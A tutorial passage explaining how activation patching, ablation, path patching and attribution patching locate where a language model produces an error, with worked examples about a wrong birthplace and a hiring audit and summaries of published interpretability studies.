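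In the birthplace audit, she would remove the suspect heads as a group on the failing prompts that contain the false article. As a control, she would remove the same number of low-scoring heads from the same layers. If the logit difference shifts towards "Turin" only when she removes the suspect heads, they contribute to the error. She should also check the model's new output. If it is a third city, the heads helped to copy "Milan", but the model may not have stored the right birthplace, and preventing the copying would just replace one wrong answer with another.

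## How does activation patching locate where an error is produced?

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a closely matched prompt, so it changes only what differs between the two prompts. This is a narrower change than removing an attention head, which deletes everything the head carries. Researchers also call the method causal tracing, especially in work on stored facts, or causal mediation analysis, as in early work on gender bias.

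### The procedure

Suppose a model completes "Rossi's parents worked in banks. Rossi was born in" with "Turin", which is the right city for this invented politician. If "Milan" replaces "banks", the model answers "Milan". If "banks" and "Milan" are single tokens, every other word keeps its position. The auditor then works through these steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, the one with "banks", and save its activations.
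2. Run it on the base prompt, the one with "Milan", and record the Turin-minus-Milan logit difference.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as a head's output at the last token, with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat for the next activation.

The restoration score gives the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

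$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the source run, −2 in the base run and 2 after the patch, the score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The model now favours "Turin" as strongly as it favoured "Milan" before the patch. A score below 0 means the patch moved the model further towards "Milan", and a score above 1 means the patched model favours "Turin" more strongly than it did in the source run.

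The score is unreliable when the two runs barely differ. If the runs have logit differences of 0.05 and −0.05, a patch that changes the logit difference by only 0.08 also scores 0.8. The auditor should report the raw change too, and drop pairs of runs whose logit differences are very close.

A full sweep can take many runs. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a 20-token prompt has 640 places to patch the residual stream and 20,480 to patch a single head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components once the important layers and positions are known.

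### A sweep on misleading code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied residual-stream patching to code whose comments or names contradict what it does. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In one, the description and the code agreed. In the other two, a small change to either the description or the code, such as replacing "even" with "odd", made them conflict.

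They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict each function's output. Accuracy was 39.7 points lower on average when the description and the code conflicted, and many of the wrong answers were what the misleading description implied. The researchers then patched between the matched versions, in both directions, at every layer and at every position from the first changed token onwards. (Earlier positions are identical in both runs, because attention only looks backwards.)

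| Position | Median of the best restoration scores | Typical layer of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words | 1.01 | 2 |
| Tokens in between | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| The last token | 1.00 | 23–26 |

The high scores in the first and last rows are almost guaranteed. If two prompts differ in one word, patching that word at the input turns the base prompt into the source prompt. Patching the last token after the final layer gives the source run's output, whatever happened earlier. An auditor therefore learns very little about the error from strong effects at those two places.

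The tokens in between are more informative. In one example, the information about "odd" was recoverable at the digit 0 in the code's test for even numbers. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens with a score of at least 0.3, and a typical run had just one. This narrows the search for the heads that move the misleading information to a few positions. The median of 0.52 covers only tokens that passed the threshold, each at its best layer, so it overstates the effect of a typical token.

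### Two directions

Patching an activation from the correct run into the failing run, called "denoising", tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching in the reverse direction, called "noising", tests whether the correct activation is necessary to keep the right answer. The score for noising uses the same formula with the source and base exchanged, so a score of 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the failing run's preference for "Milan".

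The results can differ completely. Suppose two heads each supply the information that Rossi was born in Turin, and the word "Milan" disrupts both. In one model, either head is enough for the right answer, while in another, a later layer needs both.

| Case | Repair one head in the failing run | Disrupt one head in the correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Logit difference rises from −2 to 3 | Stays at 3 |
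| Both heads are needed | Stays at −2 | Falls from 3 to −2 |

An auditor would miss both redundant heads if she only disrupted heads one at a time, and both jointly required heads if she only repaired them one at a time. Patching two heads together would reveal either pair, but 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs, so running single patches in both directions first takes much less compute.

Redundancy in real models is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on "backup" components, which become active when another component fails and replace about 70% of its contribution. If a head normally adds 1 to the logit difference, disrupting it would lower the total by only about 0.3.

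Patching that restores the correct output also may not reveal the earlier steps of a computation. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and predicts "Prize". The failing prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved value already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, since the neuron also needs the word "Peace". Patching activations from the failing prompt into the working one identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

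### Replacing a word or adding noise

Researchers can create a failing run by adding random noise to the input vectors of the important words, rather than by changing a word. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a prompt: adding noise to it and replacing its words. One test used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". After the subject was corrupted, the original MLP outputs were restored at its last token, five layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. With word replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable.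 When different numbers of layers were restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

They don't conclude that the peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper result. But another experiment suggests that noise disrupts more than the fact under study. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to a group of attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the chosen name to the output.

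On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", "John" became the correct name and the name movers attended to it in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John", the name movers gave one name a weight of 0.26 and the other 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers gave a score of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise, apparently because the noise had corrupted other information that the name movers use.

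Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement wherever suitable words exist. It also suits an audit because the failing prompt is one a user could have written.

Which word the auditor changes also affects which components patching finds. Changing only the second "John" revealed just one of the three name movers, while changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every combination of method and metric. In the Rossi example, swapping "Milan" for "banks" can find the components that respond to the distracting city, but the auditor would need another pair of prompts that differ in the politician's name to look for the components that retrieve Rossi's birthplace.

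### Metrics and groups of layers

Zhang and Nanda also compared the logit difference with the probability of the right answer. For the factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they added up the effects of patching MLPs at the last token of the subject and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

| How they made the failing run | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
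|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looks far more important than the middle tokens when the effect of patching is measured by probability. Measured by logit difference, they look about equally important if the input was corrupted by replacing words, and the middle tokens look more important if it was corrupted with noise. Someone could therefore use the same patches to draw opposite conclusions about where the model retrieves the fact.

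Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide a component that opposes the right answer. In the John and Mary task, one head is known to lower the score of the correct name. But in the failing run after word replacement, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Restoring the head lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads, whose effects had a standard deviation of 0.015. The head did stand out when the effect was measured by logit difference. For the same reason, an auditor who relies on probability could miss a head that pushes the model away from "Turin".

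Patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. For the factual prompts with noise, and with probability as the metric, Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers. The highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, the sum of the effects from patching the same layers separately. The layers may perform one step together, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing between them. Either way, the peak applies to the whole group and doesn't identify a single layer. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first, and using groups only if the individual effects are small.

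### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation also overwrites an activation, but it does so to remove a component's contribution, so the auditor must decide what counts as no contribution. Suppose a head favours "Turin" over "Milan" by 5.2 logits on the prompt about Rossi. It favours "Turin" by a similar margin for every Italian politician, averaging 5.0 logits, and by 4.8 on a matched prompt about someone else.

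| Type of ablation | Replacement value | Direct change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 |
| Mean | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Resampled from the other prompt | 4.8 | −0.4 |

Zero ablation makes the head look crucial, although the head has almost no information about Rossi in particular. Zeroing the head can also disrupt later layers. Mean ablation keeps what the head does on most prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it only slightly more principled than zero ablation and generally prefer resampling, which is the same operation as noising. A resampled value comes from a real run, so it is less likely to disrupt the network, but the result depends on which other prompt the auditor chose.

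In the hiring audit, zeroing an attention head's output would remove its response to the candidate's qualifications along with any response to race. Replacing that output with the one the head produces for the same CV under another name keeps the qualifications constant.

### Following a path between components

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. If patching an early head changes the answer, the head may act on the output directly or through a later head, and the restoration score does not show which. Path patching isolates one route, from a "sender" to a "receiver".

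In the version used in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the researcher first saves the activations from the base and source prompts. She reruns the base prompt with the sender's activation from the source run, holding all other attention heads at their base values, and records what the receiver would compute. Then she runs the base prompt again, overwriting only the receiver with that recorded value, and measures the logit difference. The MLPs recompute their outputs, so a path from sender to receiver may pass through them, but not through another attention head.

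For example, an early head might detect the word "Milan" and influence the answer only through a late head that copies the city. Or it might directly make the answer "Milan" more likely, while the late head amplifies its signal. Patching the early head has the same effect in both cases, but patching its direct path to the output changes the answer only in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises this approach into a method for stating and testing claims about which paths a behaviour depends on.

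The number of pairs to test grows quickly with model size. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 508,000 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Researchers reduce the search by starting at the output, finding the heads that affect it directly, and then looking for the heads that affect those. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that seem irrelevant to the task, using a quick score based partly on how much each head's input differs between the two prompts. This reduced the search by an average of 56%, and the heads eventually found overlapped substantially with those from a full search.

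### Attribution patching

Ordinary patching becomes impractical for very small components because each activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each activation in the base run, and multiplies that by how far the activation would move:

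$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{base}}}$$

If the difference between the two activations is (2, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all components at once.

Attribution patching is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the rest of the network as linear. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations where it misses important components. The first is when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token. Suppose a matching score of 6 gives that token a weight of 0.998, and the patch would lower the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. Near a score of 6, the weight barely changes with the score, so attribution patching predicts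 a fall of just 0.02 instead of 0.88.

The second problem occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but lowers it by 1.6 through later layers, its true effect is 0.4. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter changes it from −1.6 to −2, so the head's estimated effect is zero.

Kramár and colleagues correct the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and approximating only the steps that follow. For the second, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which makes accidental cancellation less likely. They then use exact patching to check the components with the largest estimates. This removes false positives, but it misses components whose estimates were too low to be checked. To look for those, they patch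 random groups of the remaining components.

### The second-order correction

A correction proposed in June 2026 deals with the approximation more generally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, so correcting only the nearest non-linear step is not enough. They add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature:

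$$\Delta\text{LD} \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Calculating the new term takes one more backward pass but doesn't require building the whole matrix. If the first term is 1.0 and the second is −0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.4.

A large second term relative to the first is a warning sign, because when the ratio of their sizes is near 1, the correction could cancel the original estimate. In the example, the ratio is 0.6. In tests on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that inaccurate.

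When the patch is large, even the curved approximation can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into several small steps. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are the results for some of their 14 tests:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
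|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step version works very well on two of the three John and Mary tests but helps much less with factual recall, the task most like a question about a birthplace. This may be partly because the factual tests replaced a word with a random token, which could change the activations more than a well-chosen word would. When the researchers swapped one named thing for another, the correction reduced errors by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M. They don't report that test for the larger models.

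An auditor investigating a single complaint may not need attribution patching. She can patch each of 1,024 heads at all positions at once, which takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching is useful for examining individual neurons or many pairs, but its results are approximate, so she should still confirm the leading candidates with exact patches.

### How the methods compare on a benchmark

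The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks: the John and Mary task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first part of the benchmark, each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The researchers keep the highest-ranked ones and patch all the others with activations from a contrasting prompt. If the chosen connections are enough to explain the behaviour, the logit difference should barely change. They measure this with

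$$f = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{kept}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

which has the same form as the restoration score. "Kept" refers to the model with only the chosen connections intact, "none" to the model with everything patched and "full" to the unaltered model. The final score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 as the share of connections kept grows from 0 to 100%, so lower is better.

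| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 | John and Mary, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
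| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts' input vectors, performed best on average. Information flow routes, an observational method that ranks connections by vector similarity, was usually better than random but worse than attribution patching of connections. Whole components did poorly partly because the benchmark's size measure counts keeping one component as keeping all of its outgoing connections.

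Exact patching ranked first on one task but did badly on the others, which is surprising because attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. The two-head examples have the same problem. Exact patching correctly measures the effect of one change, but a list of the largest individual effects may still explain the whole behaviour poorly.

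On the benchmark, replacing activations with those from a contrasting prompt also identified better sets of connections than replacing them with averages. This is partly because the benchmark's scoring also replaces activations with those from a contrasting prompt.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team noticed that a connection's estimated effect could be positive on some examples and negative on others, so they repeatedly resampled the examples and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Together with other changes to how they selected connections, this matched or slightly improved on the best earlier scores for several tasks. It did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching (lower is better). An auditor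 can use the same resampling to check whether a head's effect depends on a few unusual CVs.

The second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a specific quantity, such as the answer the model has chosen, within an activation. They change the part thought to hold the quantity and check whether the model gives the answer they predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, directions trained for this purpose produced the predicted answer 88% of the time on average across layers. Selecting individual entries of the activation achieved 82%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features 70%. For the "carry the one" step in addition, all three methods scored between 31% and 33% in the same model.

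Mueller and colleagues based these rankings on models that do well on each task, and in the second part they dropped every example the model answered incorrectly. A method that finds how a model retrieves a correct answer may be worse at finding why it produces a wrong one, so the auditor should test her chosen method on the failing prompts by patching the components it ranks highest, first one at a time and then together.

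## What may be concluded from a patching result?

A patch shows how the output changes when one activation changes, on the prompts the auditor used. The broader conclusions she usually wants to draw can be wrong. A head may matter even if patching it leaves "Milan" in place, and a layer may be the wrong one to repair even if patching it brings back "Turin".

### When a patch has no effect

A component can contribute to an error even if patching it changes very little, as with the two redundant heads. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still shatters if only one rock is removed, so testing the rocks one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

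Neurons can be redundant in this way if a later component saturates, meaning that it barely responds to more input once it is strongly active. Suppose two neurons each send an input of 4 to a component whose output is $\sigma(s - 2)$, where $s$ is its total input and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a logistic probe:

| Active neurons | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.998 |
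| Either one | 4 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.12 |

Removing either of two neurons lowers the output by 0.12, while removing both lowers it by 0.88. An auditor who ignores effects below 0.2 would discard both neurons. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Components' effects usually add up, so each component has an effect that patching can detect.

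Researchers have better evidence for self-repair, in which a normally inactive component takes over when another one fails. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. The John and Mary task has backup heads that behave like this, and a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in large language models. Patching the main head then understates its contribution, and patching the backup alone reveals nothing because it is inactive while the main head works. The auditor can find the backup by repeating the sweep with the main head disabled.

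In the hiring audit, the auditor might disable an attention head that carries information about race and find that the gap in the model's outputs for two names stays the same. She can't conclude that the head contributed nothing to the gap, since another head may have compensated for its loss.

A component can also affect the next one without affecting the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the word "Milan" in a prompt might activate a head that suppresses copied cities, which keeps the answer at "Turin", but the answer would also be "Turin" if the prompt didn't contain "Milan". An auditor who traces a chain of effects through a model's components therefore has to test whether the start of the chain affects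 the answer.

Measuring only the answer, on the other hand, can hide how an important component gets its information. Earlier researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature that helps Pythia-70M continue numbered lists, but their method showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the next token, and found earlier features that respond to single numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences. An auditor who has found a head that copies "Milan" can likewise patch earlier components and measure the change in that head's output.

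### When a direction works through a dormant pathway

To isolate one concept, such as gender, researchers often patch a single direction instead of a component's whole output. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\, v$$

Researchers can find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

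They demonstrate this with a tiny network that takes a number $x$ and returns the same number. Its three hidden values are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The network passes the number along through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains the number but is disconnected, since it has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is always zero. These are the results of patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

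| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Along the mixed direction, the patch takes the difference between the two runs along $h_1$ and writes part of it into $h_2$. This creates a path to the output that the network never uses by itself, so the mixed direction only seems to carry the number.

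Many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so disconnected directions span at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the John and Mary task. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, both meant to encode which name comes first. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely on average.

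| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output, was removed. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, which in this case is the part that the name movers can't use when deciding where to attend. The method can therefore find directions that the model does use.

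In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They say that if a direction switches only 4.2% of answers, the search for one has failed. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

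The reply also criticises an experiment in which a patch made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only switch the model's answer to the other one in that pair.

Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects $h_3$, the direction that the tiny network really uses. When they remove the disconnected part of $h_3$ and patch along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. However, they don't scale the remaining vector back to length 1. With that scaling, which the code that Makelov and colleagues used includes, the output is 5 for both $h_3$ and the mixed direction, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because one can describe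 the same three hidden values in a way that swaps the directions' roles.

The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP provides separate evidence. Wu and colleagues also found the information about name order in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching switched 70% of answers, and found hardly any in the MLP. Both groups would therefore warn an auditor against concluding that the information is in that MLP. If patching along a trained "gender direction" in an MLP changes hiring decisions, she should also patch the whole MLP. If that has no effect, she has little reason to think that the MLP normally carries gender into the decision.

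### Where an error arises and where to fix it

An auditor who has located an error will probably want to repair the model at that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this is the best place to make a change. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and did two things with each:

1. They traced the fact by adding noise to the subject's name, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and recording how much of the right answer's probability came back.
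2. They edited the weights of one MLP layer with a method called ROME, so that the model would give a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The edit was repeated at nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the restoration effect and the edits' success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

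The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely imitates the tracing procedure, but even then tracing added only about 3 points.

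Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model builds up at others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that a ROME edit works much like an intervention on one direction in an MLP, so it could act through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. When they removed the disconnected part from such interventions, the scores fell below 0.001. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

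Tracing still shows where a model carries information while it answers. Hase and colleagues note that it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Localisation can also suggest what an auditor could test next. If the wrong birthplace comes from heads that copy from a pasted article, other articles may cause similar errors. If it arises at the politician's name, the model may also answer other questions about him incorrectly.

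To choose a repair, the auditor should compare several directly, including changes at layers that tracing didn't identify. She should check that each one works on paraphrases of the question and leaves the answers about similar people unchanged. The study is only indirect evidence for her case because Hase and colleagues replaced right answers with wrong ones, while she wants to do the reverse, and they used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

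### Do results carry over to other prompts?

Researchers often combine patching results into a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. They usually average each connection's effect over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. This assumes that the model performs the task in much the same way on every prompt.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested the assumption by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun, in sentences built from several templates. They compared circuits by the share of connections in common:

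$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. The overlap within groups makes it unlikely that noise in the method produced the difference between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in another small model.

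A repair based on a circuit found on one prompt could backfire on another. In one case, using such a circuit to push a model towards plural verbs on a different prompt moved it towards singular verbs instead.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion without patching. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does, then remove those components' contributions mathematically to check that the attention weight falls. On the John and Mary task, the circuits in GPT-2 depended heavily on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depended on smaller changes in wording. When they ran the task in four languages, the model reused many of its components, but the information those components passed to each other was often specific to the language. An auditor who finds the same head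 on two kinds of prompt may therefore be wrong to assume that it does the same thing on both.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the task can be worded in unlimited ways. This is a serious problem for the birthplace complaint, because users can ask the question however they like. It matters less in the hiring audit if the employer always uses the same prompt, since the auditor then only needs an explanation for that prompt.

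Results can also change with the sample of prompts, even when the wording stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt in a set of John and Mary prompts. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the instability doesn't come only from fast approximations such as attribution patching. The circuits also changed when they resampled the prompts or changed settings such as whether to combine effects by mean or median.

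Better methods can reduce some of this instability. Wu and colleagues modified attribution patching with integrated gradients to weight each gradient in proportion to how far the activation moves at that step. On four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the modified method's circuits agreed with each other at least as well as the original's, and often better. The modification can't remove the differences between templates, which seem to come from the model itself.

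Some of the variation between prompts comes from the scoring. On one verb prompt, a circuit's error reached about 20, where 0 is perfect, although most prompts with the same template had low errors. Wu and colleagues found that most of these extreme errors occur on prompts where the full model barely changes its preference between the two verbs. Restoration scores also become unreliable in this case.

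### Checks before reporting a result

Suppose the auditor patches 1,024 heads on 80 pairs of CVs and picks the head with the largest effect on the hiring gap. As with picking a probe's best layer, that head's measured effect is probably too high, so she should choose the head using 40 pairs and measure its effect on the other 40. If the employer uses several prompts, she should repeat the measurement on each, because changing only the names in one template wouldn't show whether the result depends on the template.

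Suppose the patch reduces the gap by an average of 0.30 logits across the 40 fresh pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.60 between pairs. The standard error is $0.60/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.095, so the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49. The head appears to contribute to the gap, but how much is uncertain.

This interval doesn't show whether she would have picked the same head from another sample. To find out, she can use the bootstrap, which Méloux and colleagues recommend. She draws 40 pairs at random from the 40 used to choose the head, allowing repeats, and ranks all the heads again. If she does this 100 times and the head comes first in only 35, she should report the other leading candidates too.

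She also needs to know how much an arbitrary change would reduce the gap. She can patch 200 randomly chosen heads from the same layers on the 40 fresh pairs. If only three reduce the gap by 0.30 or more, a randomly picked head has about a 2% chance ((3 + 1)/(200 + 1)) of an effect this large. For a trained direction, a fairer control is to randomise the component's weights and train another direction in the same way, because training can find an effective direction even in a randomised component.

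Finally, she can test the explanation with a different kind of intervention. If patching suggests that a head copies "Milan" from a pasted article, she can block the head's attention to that word instead of patching its output. The logit difference should again move towards "Turin". If it doesn't, the head may be getting the city from another position. Mueller also recommends patching in both directions, so the auditor should insert the suspect activation into a prompt that the model normally answers correctly and check whether it now answers "Milan".

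## Which tool fits which question, and in what order?

An auditor should choose a tool by the claim she wants to make. If she only needs to know whether the model took "Milan" from a pasted article, she can change the city in the article and ask again. To show that one attention head contributes to the error, she has to change that head's output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, compare methods for finding the source of a behaviour. They rate the logit lens as cheap but only correlational, probes as costlier but still weak evidence of causation, and patching as strong evidence at a high cost. The costs in this table follow similar lines:

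| Question | Tool | Access needed | Relative cost | Control to run | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the information come from? | Attention inspection | Attention weights and value vectors | Low | Check whether a change in the attention sink explains the pattern | This head read from these positions |
| Is it represented? | Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Medium | Random labels, unseen names, a classifier that sees only the text | A probe can read it at this layer, on data like this |
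| Is it copied? | Edit to the source text, then induction scores | The prompt for the edit, attention weights for the scores | Low | An edit to an irrelevant sentence | The answer follows the source text, and these heads may be copying it |
| Does this component matter? | Activation patching or ablation | Ability to change activations | High | The same change to random components in the same layers | This change moves the logit difference by this much on these prompts |
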